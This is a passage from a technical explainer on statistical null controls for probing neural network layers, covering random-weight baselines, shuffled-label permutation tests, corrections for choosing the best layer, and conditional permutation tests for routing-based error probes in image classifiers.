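The increment also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In the geography experiment, the null kept the trained embeddings, so the increment measured what the later layers add to them. But the *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.45 at the embeddings is largely a product of training, because a random embedding does not place Lyon near Marseille. If the embeddings had also been random, the floor would probably have been far lower and the increment larger. Both controls are valid, but the claim that a model "beats a random network" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which weights were random.

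The choice of whether to reset the embeddings may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about how easily a probe can memorise words from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained embeddings and found that a linear probe scored about 76% on random word labels, compared with 71% on ELMo's trained first layer. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found the reverse in GPT-2, with 35.76% for the untrained network and 48.75% for the trained one, but they reset the network's parameters, apparently including the embeddings.

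When accuracy is near 100%, a small gain can remove a large share of the errors. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, probes on trained layers were only 2.1 points more accurate than probes on random layers, but this nearly halved the error rate, from 4.3% to 2.2%.

A random network can also differ from a trained one in ways unrelated to the property under study. Its activations may have a different scale, or may all point in similar directions, which can make a probe harder to train. Some of the increment could then reflect how easily the probe learns rather than what the activations contain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's trained prompt is probably an extreme case. It was the best method on the trained network but barely beat always guessing the most common tag on the random one, even though probes could still extract usable information about the words from the random network.

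### Which claim each null supports

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent for choosing a probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's results agree with this for ordinary probes, since the linear probe has higher selectivity than the probe with hidden layers and also learns less from a random network. The trained prompt is an exception, because it has the lowest selectivity of the three but learns almost nothing from a random network.

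As evidence about a network, however, the nulls support different claims.

| Null | Where it should score | What a higher real score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | At guessing | The activations carry information about the label | Whether the probe only recognises words |
| One random label per word | Often far above guessing | The real labels are easier to read than arbitrary labels for the same words | Whether training produced this structure |
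| Random weights | Often above guessing | Training made the label easier to read | Whether the network uses the information |

A result can pass the test in the first row and fail the one in the third, as BERT's sentiment probes did and as BIOT's did for Alzheimer's disease. It can also fail only the second. On ELMo's dependency task, the untuned grammar probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7. In the comparison of representations, however, its accuracy was six points higher than on the untrained layer (92.5% against 86.5%).

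Méloux and colleagues list other nulls that need little computation, such as re-initialising a single block of the network or rotating the activations at random. Rotation does not change the score of an ordinary linear probe. If *Q* is the rotation and *w* is the probe's original weights, the weights *Qw* give the same predictions on the rotated activations as *w* gave on the originals. *Qw* also has the same length as *w*, so the usual penalty on large weights stays the same. Every random rotation would therefore give the real score, and the *p*-value would be 1 however much the network had learned. Rotation is a suitable null for claims about single neurons or dimensions, because it mixes them together.

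*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses several nulls to test whether probes can tell text that a language model has memorised from other text. With shuffled labels, the probes scored about 0.5. A second null, which measured how well the probes could tell texts apart for reasons other than memorisation, was roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. A probe with an accuracy of 0.75 on Mistral would therefore be no evidence of memorisation, even though it would be well above the shuffled-label score.

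The same study compared Pythia-70M with a randomly initialised copy. After correction for the second null, the probe's advantage averaged 0.323 over the trained layers and 0.188 over the random ones, so the architecture and the text alone produced more than half of it. In the random copy, the advantage was largest at the first layer (0.327) and had disappeared by the last (−0.042), while in the trained network it peaked at the fourth (0.643). Training therefore seems to matter most in the middle of the network, but the comparison used only one random copy, so it can't show how much the results would vary between random initialisations.

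## The chance floor for the best layer of a network

A researcher who probes every layer of a network and reports the highest score is more likely to report a score that is high by chance. The shuffled-label score must also be the highest across those layers, or the chance floor will be too low. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to judge whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 exam questions, paired each with one right and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite the pairs in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained the probes on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in every style. They probed every second layer of four language models (13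 to 17 layers per model) and reported the highest-scoring layer for each test set.

They report AUROCs of 0.710 to 0.770 with real labels. With shuffled training labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, which they take as confirmation that the probes detect correctness. At the best layer, however, the shuffled scores averaged 0.557 and ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 across the 16 combinations of model and style.

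The mean of 0.488 is useful for checking centring, but it is the wrong floor, because the real scores come from the best layer and this mean comes from all of them. For a single model and style, 0.622 is probably too strict, since it is the highest of 16 best-layer scores. The fair floor would be the 95th percentile of the best-layer score over many shuffles of that one combination. Mishra and colleagues give only one shuffled score per combination, with no spread, so their figures do not yield that percentile. They do allow a comparison of best layer with best layer:

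| Style | Real labels, best layer | Shuffled labels, best layer | Margin over 0.488 | Margin over shuffled best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 | 0.287 | 0.236 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.175 + 0.065 = 0.240 | 0.175 |
| Slang | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.208 | 0.138 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.143 | 0.053 |

In the patient row, the margin over 0.488 is 0.240 with the real labels. Shuffled labels also gained 0.065 over 0.488 at their best layer, so only the remaining 0.175 counts in favour of the real labels.

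The conclusion holds for three of the four styles. On held-out questions, all 12 textbook, patient and slang scores were at least 0.660, above the highest shuffled score. The range of 0.710 to 0.770 excludes the clinical shorthand, where the four models scored 0.607, 0.613, 0.623 and 0.681. These scores exceeded their shuffled counterparts by only 0.031 to 0.069. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a single layer at chance has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so these margins are weak evidence.

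Choosing the layer in advance avoids the problem. Mishra and colleagues also tested their probes on 500 questions from a different exam, using the layer that had done best on the first one. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.564, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.59. A best-layer score of 0.564 on the first exam would have been typical of shuffled labels. But nobody searched the layers on the new questions, so 0.5 is a reasonable comparison and the small effect is probably real.

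### One shuffle for every layer

If the best layer is chosen and scored on the same data, the null distribution has to include the search over layers. The *maximum-statistic* permutation test does this as follows.

1. Score a probe at every layer with the real labels and record the highest score, *M*.
2. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Retrain and score the probe at every layer, and record the highest score, *M*\*.
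4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.

The *p*-value comes from the usual formula, with *M* as the observed score and the *M*\* values as the null scores. The 95th percentile of the *M*\* values is a floor for all the layers together. If no layer carries information about the labels, the familywise error rate, the probability that at least one layer exceeds the floor, is about 5%.

Suppose a network has 27 layers, and each layer's AUROC under chance follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.04. The chance floor for one layer, set at the 95th percentile, is 0.566. If the 27 scores are independent, the probability that at least one exceeds 0.566 is 1 − 0.95<sup>27</sup>, or 75%. For that probability to be 5%, each layer must stay below the floor with probability 0.95<sup>1/27</sup>, or 0.9981, which raises the floor to 0.616.

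Real layers are far from independent, because each one makes a limited change to the output of the layer before. Suppose instead that the scores of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9. The best layer then has fewer real chances to get lucky:

| | Independent layers | Correlation of 0.9 | Identical layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median best score under chance | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Probability that some layer exceeds 0.566 | 75% | 15% | 5% |
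| Fair floor for the best layer | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.566 |

A best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would be significant in the second case but not in the first. A Bonferroni correction for 27 tests gives a floor of about 0.616 in all three cases, which is stricter than necessary when layers are similar. The permutation test applies the same shuffle to every layer, so it gives the right floor without an estimate of the correlation. If each layer had a separate shuffle, the null scores would be nearly independent, and the floor would rise towards 0.616 even if the real layers were almost identical.

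The maximum should cover every combination of settings the researcher tried. A researcher who also tried three token positions and four penalty strengths picked the best of 27 × 3 × 4 = 324 scores, so each shuffle should also compute all 324 scores and keep the best.

The same correction applies to scores that measure how similar two networks are. Comparing every layer of one 27-layer network with every layer of another gives 729 scores, and the highest will look impressive even if the networks are unrelated. The null distribution comes from repeatedly shuffling which inputs correspond, applying each shuffle to all 729 layer pairs, and keeping the highest score from each shuffle.

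### Layers with wider and narrower nulls

So far every layer has had the same spread under chance, but Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, studied a measure whose spread depends on the layer. They had four language models play 144 simple two-player, two-action games. At each layer they estimated one direction in the activations that followed the payoff incentive for an action and another that separated the model's eventual choices. A small angle between the two would suggest that the layer represents incentive and choice in a similar way.

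Incentive and choice are correlated across the games because the models tend to choose the action with the higher payoff. The angle expected by chance between their directions is therefore smaller than the roughly 90° expected for unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions. To estimate it, Ferraz and colleagues shuffled the games while keeping each game's incentive and choice together. The median angle under this null was near 55°. In the last layer of GPT-OSS, the measured angle was 39.0°, which is far below 90° but not significantly below the null (*p* = 0.28).

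They also calculated the null separately at each layer, because its width depends on how the activations vary there. A direction estimated from shuffled labels tends to lie where the activations vary most. If λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the variance along the *i*-th principal axis, the cosine of the angle between two directions from unrelated shuffles has a spread of roughly 1/√*k*, where

*k* = (Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>.

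This *k* is the effective number of dimensions. It equals the total number of dimensions if the activations vary equally along every axis, and 1 if they vary along only one. The spread of the cosine is 0.1, or about 6° around a right angle, in a layer with 100 effective dimensions, and 0.5, or about 30°, in a layer with four. An angle that would be remarkable in the 100-dimensional case could easily occur by chance in the four-dimensional one, so a single threshold for the whole network would give false positives in some layers and miss real alignment in others.

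Unequal spreads also complicate the maximum-statistic test. Suppose two layers have chance spreads of 0.02 and 0.06 around an AUROC of 0.5. The highest shuffled scores almost always come from the noisier layer, so the joint floor is about 0.60. A score of 0.58 in the quieter layer would fail, although it is four spreads above chance. The solution is to subtract each layer's null mean and divide by its null spread before taking the maximum, for both the real labels and every shuffle. If the two layers are independent, the floor is then 1.95 spreads above the mean, which is 0.539 for the quieter layer and 0.617 for the noisier one.

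Ferraz and colleagues drew 200 new permutations at every layer. This gives each layer's null the correct width, but using the same 200 throughout would too, because the width comes from the layer's own activations. With new draws, the null angles at different layers are unconnected, so the draws cannot provide a null for the smallest angle across layers or for a run of small angles. In an 80-layer model with no alignment, about four layers would have an uncorrected *p*-value below 0.05. For this reason, they call their layer-by-layer results exploratory.

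### A baseline that changes with depth

The maximum-statistic test corrects only for the search over layers. Shuffling the labels removes every difference between the two classes, so the score with the real labels can beat the null because of a difference that is irrelevant to the question. *Excess Separability* ran into this problem when testing whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. The probe has to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can succeed even if the model memorised nothing.

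A natural remedy is to subtract a *nuisance baseline*, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only features unrelated to memorisation. *Excess Separability* gives this classifier the average word embedding, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities an independent language model assigns to the text. The excess at each layer is the probe's accuracy minus this baseline.

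The largest excess was a poor test statistic. In simulations with surface differences but no memorisation, its false positive rate was 3.0% when the baseline had 96 features, 53.0% with 400 and 98.8% with 1,200. The extra features made the baseline classifier harder to train, and its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%. The excess grew by the same amount, so the result depended on how many features the researcher gave the baseline.

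A *contrast* avoids this by comparing layers with one another. It gives each layer a weight *w*<sub>*l*</sub>, with negative weights for early layers and positive weights for late ones, so that the weights add up to zero. If *a*<sub>*l*</sub> is the probe's accuracy at layer *l* and *b* is the nuisance baseline, then

Σ *w*<sub>*l*</sub>(*a*<sub>*l*</sub> − *b*) = Σ *w*<sub>*l*</sub>*a*<sub>*l*</sub> − *b* Σ *w*<sub>*l*</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>*l*</sub>*a*<sub>*l*</sub>.

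The baseline cancels out of the contrast. The contrast is also a single number that the researcher specifies in advance, so it needs no correction for choosing a layer. With this contrast, the false positive rate stayed at or below 2.5% for all three baseline sizes.

This works only if surface differences are equally easy to read at every depth. Shuffled labels give accuracies near 50% at every layer, so the null contrast is centred on zero. If topic or style becomes easier to read in later layers, the real contrast is positive even without memorisation. The test gave false positives in 28.3% of runs when the simulated surface difference grew by 25% with depth, and in 71.7% when it grew by 50%. In a second simulator, noise built up from layer to layer, and accuracy fell from 75.4% at the embedding to 65.7% at the last layer. The contrast was negative, and the test could not detect memorisation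 even when it was present.

The solution in *Excess Separability* is to measure how surface differences change with depth and subtract the result, which it calls recentring. It splits reference questions into two groups by some surface feature, such as length. The model has seen neither group, so whatever a probe finds between them comes from the text alone. It adjusts the split until the two groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding as the suspect and reference questions are. If *r*<sub>*l*</sub> is the probe's accuracy on this split, the recentred contrast is

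*T* = Σ *w*<sub>*l*</sub>(*a*<sub>*l*</sub> − *r*<sub>*l*</sub>).

For example, suppose the accuracies at an early, a middle and a late layer are 60%, 65% and 70%, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1, so the contrast is 10 points. If the accuracies on the split of reference questions are 60%, 64% and 69%, its contrast is 9 points, and only 1 point remains as possible evidence of memorisation.

Recentring brought the false positive rate down to 5.0% at both 25% and 50% growth. Across all settings, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%, but each estimate came from only 40 to 60 simulated data sets, so these rates are rough.

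A baseline built from half as many questions as the main comparison gave too many false positives because extra training data does not improve a probe equally at every layer. The smaller baseline is therefore lower and also has a different shape across layers, which the zero-sum weights cannot cancel. This effect did not appear in the second simulator, but matching the numbers is easy if the researcher collects twice as many reference questions as suspect ones from the start.

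Resampling the questions with a fixed probe gave more false positives than shuffling and refitting because it doesn't account for the somewhat different weights the probe would have learned from other training questions. The error is moderate, since the false positive rate never rose above 8.7%.

On real models, recentring had a problem that had not appeared in the simulations. *Excess Separability* tested two versions of a model whose developers had deliberately put the same benchmark questions into the training data, seven times for one version and 50 times for the other. One of the four tests was significant (*p* = 0.0075), for the version with seven copies. The tests for the version with 50 copies, where the contamination should have been easier to detect, gave *p* = 0.08 and *p* = 0.21.

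If a correction is estimated from data, the null has to include the correction's error, or the correction can produce the kind of false positive it was meant to prevent. The permutation test had treated the recentring term as exact, but that term depends on how the reference questions are split. Over eight random splits, its spread was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null. The variances of independent errors add, so with a ratio of 1.31, the total spread is √(1 + 1.31<sup>2</sup>), or 1.65, times that of the null. The original *p*-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a score about 2.4 spreads above the null mean, but with the larger spread, the score is only about 1.5 spreads above it. The corrected *p*-value was 0.0745.

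### Making thousands of permutations cheap

Refitting every layer for every shuffle can take a lot of computing. With 27 layers, five folds and 2,000 shuffles, it means training 270,000 probes. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, makes nearly all of this work unnecessary.

Let *X* be the training activations, with one row per example, *y* the training labels coded as −1 and 1, and λ the strength of the penalty. The prediction for a held-out example with activations *x* is

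*x*<sup>T</sup>(*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>*y*.

Everything to the left of *y* depends only on the activations, so a researcher can calculate it once for every held-out example and store the results as the rows of a matrix Π. The predictions for any set of labels are then Π*y*. Multiplying Π by a shuffled *y* gives exactly the predictions that retraining the probe on the shuffled labels would give.

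With 1,000 questions in each set and 2,048 activations per question, *Excess Separability* needed 6.5 seconds to build the matrix and 1.2 milliseconds for each shuffle. Two thousand shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for refitting. Logistic regression does not allow this shortcut, because its predictions are not a linear function of the labels.

The shortcut is exact only if no part of Π depends on the labels. A researcher who tunes λ on the real labels, or uses them to balance the folds, has to repeat that step for every shuffle or choose a method that ignores the labels.

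Memory can become the limit instead, since Π has a row and a column for every example. For 49 layers, 3,000 examples and five ways of dividing the examples into folds, storing all the matrices would take 17.6 gigabytes, while processing one layer at a time would take 0.36 gigabytes. The maximum-statistic test can be run one layer at a time, because the researcher can save the list of shuffles, apply it to each layer in turn, and keep only the highest score so far for each shuffle.

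### Finding the first layer with a signal

Some researchers want to know where a property first becomes readable rather than where it is clearest. Picking the first layer above its own 5% threshold is unreliable because, with dozens of layers, one will often pass by chance. A common safeguard is to require several consecutive layers above the threshold. Ferraz and colleagues, for instance, placed the start of the alignment between incentive and choice at the first of three consecutive layers with *p* below 0.05.

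Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *One Mistake, Three Layers*. They first simulated a 65-stage network in which a signal appeared at stage 20. When the signal was weak and the noise at neighbouring stages was correlated at 0.9, the three-layer rule placed the signal's start at stage 1. With independent noise, it gave stage 22. Requiring five layers gave the correct stage in the correlated case, but the 95% interval still ran from stage 0 to stage 22, so the exact match was partly luck. All versions of the rule found a strong signal at the right stage.

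The three-layer rule fails for the same reason as the three-voxel rule in the salmon scan: neighbours tend to pass the threshold together.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then measured the error rates on a real network, Boltz-1, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. Their probes used the activations after each of 48 blocks to predict which parts of a protein form the pocket where another molecule binds. For the null, they shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and used each shuffle at all 48 blocks, so every shuffle gave a complete curve over depth that kept the real correlation between neighbouring blocks. The threshold at each block was the fifth-highest of the 100 null scores, which a new null score would exceed with a probability of at most 5/101.

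The false positive rate comes from testing each null curve against thresholds from the other 99. The ranges below cover four groups of proteins, and the last column gives what the rate would be if the 48 layers were independent and each passed 5% of the time.

| Consecutive layers required | False onsets in shuffled data | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
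| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

Correlation between layers makes it less likely that at least one layer passes by chance, but much more likely that several in a row do. Shuffling the labels separately for each layer ignores this correlation, so it makes the floor for the best layer too strict and makes a run of three layers look like far better evidence than it is.

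With 100 null curves, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the five-layer results are all compatible with the intended 5%. A deeper network, or one whose layers resemble each other more, may need a run longer than five layers. Researchers can find the right length from their own null curves by recording the longest run above the threshold in each curve and requiring a real run to be longer than 95% of these longest runs.

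These error rates also weaken the evidence for late alignment in Ferraz and colleagues' study. By their three-layer rule, alignment started at layer 56 in two related Qwen models and at layer 37 in a Llama model, each with 80 layers. The rule may well have a false positive rate above 10% in networks that deep. Chance alone is a less likely explanation because all three models showed alignment only in later layers, but the exact layer numbers deserve little weight.

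In Boltz-1, the thresholds hardly changed with depth, varying by about 0.003 within each group of proteins. This differs from the angles in the strategic games, probably because the studies measured different things. The spread of a held-out score depends largely on the number of test examples, which is the same at every layer, whereas the angle between two fitted directions depends directly on how the activations vary. A single threshold would have worked for Boltz-1, but showing this required computing the null at each layer.

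Rahimimovassagh and colleagues wanted to know whether unfamiliar pockets become readable at later blocks than familiar ones. The calibrated rule did not answer this. In all four groups the probes beat the threshold at every block, so the onset was always the first one. They then used a second measure that they had chosen in advance, the block by which a curve has made 90% of its total gain. This was block 22 for new pockets in familiar protein families, compared with blocks 14 to 17 for the other groups.

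Even if the two groups had differed in measured onset, the cause could have been signal strength rather than timing, because a weak signal crosses a fixed threshold later than a strong one that starts at the same layer. To see how large this effect could be, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues ran pairs of simulations with the same starting stage and different signal strengths. They would have interpreted a measured delay as a difference in timing only if it was longer than the delay in those pairs.

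## A shuffle control that reports false gains

Researchers can test a control by running it on data where they already know the right answer. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that predict when an image classifier will be wrong.

Some image networks vary part of their computation from picture to picture, which researchers call *routing*. They may send each patch of a picture to one of several sub-networks, change the weight given to earlier layers, or change how much each depth contributes to the answer. Liang and colleagues summarised the routing at each layer by its entropy, which is high when the weights are spread evenly and low when a few dominate. Spread-out routing could be read as a sign of uncertainty.

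The network's confidence, the probability it gives its top answer, already predicts many of its errors. Routing adds something only if it helps tell right answers from wrong ones among pictures with the same confidence.

A common test is to train one probe on confidence alone and another on confidence and routing, then compare their *log loss* on held-out pictures. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

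### Labels drawn from confidence alone

Liang and colleagues built a *known-answer null*, a data set in which routing cannot add information.

1. Take a trained network's confidence and routing for 10,000 pictures and split the pictures into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a logistic regression that predicts from confidence alone whether the network's answer is correct, and then freeze it.
3. On the second half, keep each picture's real confidence and routing, but replace the record of correct and incorrect answers with random draws from the frozen model's probabilities.
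4. Train and compare the probes on the second half.

A picture with a predicted probability of 0.8 gets the label "correct" in 80% of draws, whatever its routing. Routing may still correlate with the new labels because it correlates with confidence, but it adds nothing once confidence is known, so every reported gain is false. Görgen and colleagues also recommend simulated data with no effect. Here only the labels are simulated, so the real correlation between confidence and routing remains.

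An earlier version of this null used five label models, one for each fold, so two pictures with identical outputs could have different probabilities of being labelled correct. Liang and colleagues found such a pair and rebuilt the null with one label model per network.

The test used six networks, with 100 sets of labels drawn for each. One probe was linear, and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The probe without routing received zeros in place of the routing inputs, so both probes had the same number of inputs. A comparison counted as a gain if the 95% intervals for the improvement in log loss and in squared error both lay above zero. For a sound comparison, that should happen in roughly 2.5% of cases or fewer.

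| Comparison | Neural probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Routing against zeros, confidence only | 308 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Routing against zeros, all output descriptions | 528 of 1,920 | 0 of 1,920 |
| Routing against freely shuffled routing, all output descriptions | 308 of 1,920 | 17 of 1,920 |
| Routing against routing shuffled among similar outputs, all output descriptions | 293 of 1,920 | 12 of 1,920 |

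The last three rows also include probes that were given more of the network's output than just its confidence, such as the full list of class probabilities. The repeated 308 is a coincidence.

With confidence only, the neural probe showed a false gain 51% of the time. Comparing it with shuffled routing, which should have guarded against this, still gave false gains in 16% of all evaluations. The rates varied widely between networks, from 8 to 100 false gains out of 100 in the confidence-only comparison with zeros.

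### A baseline chosen too early

A neural probe is trained over many passes through its data, called epochs, and the researcher has to choose which epoch's weights to keep. Liang and colleagues used *MLPClassifier* from the software library scikit-learn with early stopping, which sets aside 10% of the training data, stops after 15 epochs without improvement on that part, and restores the best weights. According to the documentation, the score on the held-out part is accuracy. However, training minimises log loss, and Liang and colleagues also used log loss to compare the probes.

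Accuracy depends only on whether each predicted probability is above or below 0.5. Suppose a network gets 90% of a group of pictures right. A probe that predicts a 0.6 probability that the network is right on each picture is as accurate as one that predicts 0.9, but its log loss is 0.551 nats instead of 0.325. A probe can therefore reach its best accuracy while its probabilities are still poor, and two probes with different inputs can reach that point at different stages of training.

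To isolate the effect of this choice, Liang and colleagues trained each probe for exactly 100 epochs, then chose its weights from that run in two ways. They used 20 sets of labels on each of the six networks. Excess loss is the probe's log loss minus that of the model that generated the labels.

| Weights chosen by | False gains | Average epoch, without / with routing | Excess loss, without / with routing |
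|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 50 of 120 | 18 / 37 | 0.0264 / 0.0144 |
| Validation log loss | 0 of 120 | 56 / 42 | 0.0007 / 0.0080 |

The training runs were identical, so the choice of epoch must have caused the false gains. A formula from a companion study by the same group, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, shows how:

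measured gain = true information + *e*<sub>without</sub> − *e*<sub>with</sub>,

where *e* is the amount by which each probe falls short of the best possible predictor from its inputs. The true information here is zero. Choosing by accuracy gives a gain of 0.0264 − 0.0144, or about 0.012 nats, all of it due to the underfitted baseline. Choosing by log loss gives −0.0073 nats, because the probe with routing has more inputs to fit and none of them help.

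Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separately written probe in PyTorch. In this repeat, false gains fell from 83 of 120 to none. When they replaced routing with Gaussian noise, false gains fell from 80 to none, so the fault does not depend on any property of routing. Which networks were affected did depend on the software. One network gave 1 false gain in 20 with scikit-learn and 20 in 20 with PyTorch.

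They then used log loss throughout the benchmark, both to decide when to stop training and to choose which weights to keep. False gains against zeros fell from 528 to none, and false gains against freely shuffled routing fell from 308 to 27, or 1.4%. The mismatch therefore affected the shuffle control too, although the 100-epoch experiment showed the cause only for the comparison with zeros.

### Shuffling labels and shuffling one input

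Even with well-trained probes, shuffling the routing tests a different hypothesis from shuffling the labels.

| What the researcher shuffles | Link between confidence and labels | Link between routing and confidence | Hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Broken | Kept | Confidence and routing together say nothing about errors |
| Routing, freely | Kept | Broken | Routing is unrelated to confidence and errors |
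| Routing, among pictures with similar confidence | Kept | Roughly kept | Routing adds nothing to confidence |

Shuffling the labels would help little here, because confidence alone would beat that null. Shuffling the routing freely preserves the relation between confidence and errors but breaks the one between routing and confidence. Real routing can then beat shuffled routing just because it repeats information about confidence in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

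Liang and colleagues give a small example that can be extended to shuffling. Let an output *O* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let routing be *R* = *O*<sup>2</sup>. The answer is correct with probability 0.73 if *O* is −1 or 1, and 0.50 if *O* is 0. *R* adds no information because it can be calculated from *O*. But a linear probe on *O* cannot represent a curve that is high at both ends, so its best prediction is 0.65 every time. Adding *R* lets the probe predict the right probabilities and lowers its log loss by 0.0257 nats. A shuffled *R* would not help, so the real *R* would beat it by the same amount, even with unlimited data.

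A similar problem arises when researchers measure an input's importance by shuffling it at test time, without retraining the model. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) shows that this common method can make an irrelevant input seem important if that input correlates with a relevant one.

Suppose the outcome is *x*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, and *x*<sub>2</sub> has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*<sub>1</sub>. Both have a variance of 1. A model fitted to limited data might learn 0.8*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.2*x*<sub>2</sub>. Apart from the noise, its error is 0.2(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), which has a mean square of only 0.008 because the two inputs are highly correlated. Shuffling *x*<sub>2</sub> raises this to 0.080, so the irrelevant input appears to reduce the mean squared error by 0.072.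 More test data would only make that figure more precise. The false gain comes from the fitted weights, so only better training can reduce it.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives a related reason to distrust this method. Free shuffling creates combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, so the model has to extrapolate.

The companion study found a false gain in practice, in 24 trained networks with real labels. Probes with real routing had a log loss 0.0003 nats lower than probes with shuffled routing, but 0.0013 nats higher than probes with confidence alone. Someone who ran only the shuffle control would have concluded that routing improved the predictions, when it had made them worse.

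### What twenty shuffles showed

On the real labels, Liang and colleagues also shuffled routing only among pictures with similar outputs. They put the pictures into groups of ten and gave each picture the routing of another in its group. They tested all 176 combinations of 22 types of network, two probes and four descriptions of the output. A combination passed if real routing beat shuffled routing in at least two separately trained networks.

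They had chosen the first shuffle as the primary result and ran 19 more to see how much that result depended on chance. Five combinations passed in the first shuffle. Across all 20 shuffles, those five passed 17, 13, 3, 2 and 1 times, so one of them passed only in the primary shuffle. Two other combinations failed in the first shuffle but passed 11 and 9 times overall. Free shuffling was no more consistent. Six combinations passed in one draw and four in another, with only two in common.

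One draw, like Leung's single shuffled run, was not enough to tell which results were typical. Even the most consistent results were weak evidence, because in all four combinations that passed at least nine times, the probe with real routing failed the test against the probe with no routing. Two of the four also used the neural probe, whose accuracy-based choice of weights was faulty.

An earlier version of this analysis averaged the predictions of the 20 shuffled probes before scoring them. This gave the control an unfair advantage, because averaging predictions usually improves them. If two probes give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an outcome that occurs, their average loss is 0.399 nats, but the loss of their average prediction, 0.7, is 0.357 nats. Liang and colleagues corrected this by scoring each shuffle separately.

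### Conditional permutation

A *conditional permutation test* shuffles one input while preserving its relation to the others. Berrett, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) and tried it on bicycle hire in Washington. They asked whether ride time depended on whether the rider was a member or a casual user. Casual users may choose different routes, so shuffling ride times freely would mix short routes with long ones. The test instead makes a swap likely only when both times would be plausible on their new routes.

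This requires a model of how the input depends on the others. Let *q*(*r* | *c*) be the estimated probability density of routing *r* at confidence *c*. For two pictures *i* and *j*, the odds of swapping their routing rather than leaving it in place are

*q*(*r<sub>j</sub>* | *c<sub>i</sub>*) *q*(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *c<sub>j</sub>*) / [*q*(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *c<sub>i</sub>*) *q*(*r<sub>j</sub>* | *c<sub>j</sub>*)].

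If the two pictures have the same confidence, the odds are 1 and the test swaps them half the time. If the model instead predicts routing entropies of 0.3 and 0.7 for the two pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the observed values match exactly, the odds are e<sup>−4</sup> and the test swaps them only 1.8% of the time.

The algorithm pairs up all the examples at random, decides whether to swap each pair, and repeats this for many rounds. Liang and colleagues made 79 shuffled copies this way and retrained the probe on each. The usual formula gives a *p*-value in steps of 1/80. They required *p* ≤ 0.025 for both log loss and squared error, so at most one copy could match or beat the real routing on each score.

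An underfitted baseline cannot cause a false positive in this test, because the gains for the real routing and every copy are calculated from the same baseline loss, so it doesn't affect their ranking. On the known-answer null, the test gave false positives in 59 of 3,840 evaluations (1.5%), even when the weights were chosen by accuracy.

The test can be too strict when inputs largely repeat one another. Chamma and colleagues note that two nearly identical inputs both get an importance of about zero, since neither adds anything to the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) likewise warns that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated inputs. This strictness is appropriate for testing whether routing adds information beyond confidence, though it would be a fault in a search for everything related to the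 outcome.

### Recovering a planted signal

A test that never reports a gain has no false positives, so Liang and colleagues also checked whether the test could detect a weak signal of known size. They replaced routing with random numbers and added a little information about the correct label to one of them. They did this 20 times at each strength in two settings, a Swin network trained on ten image classes and a DeiT network trained on 100. All probes in this table used the corrected choice of weights.

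| Setting | Planted signal (nats) | Mean gain over zeros (nats) | Detected against zeros | Detected against one free shuffle | Detected by conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0 | −0.0090 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Swin | 0.0049 | −0.0040 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Swin | 0.0098 | +0.0009 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DeiT | 0 | −0.0126 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
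| DeiT | 0.0051 | −0.0078 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
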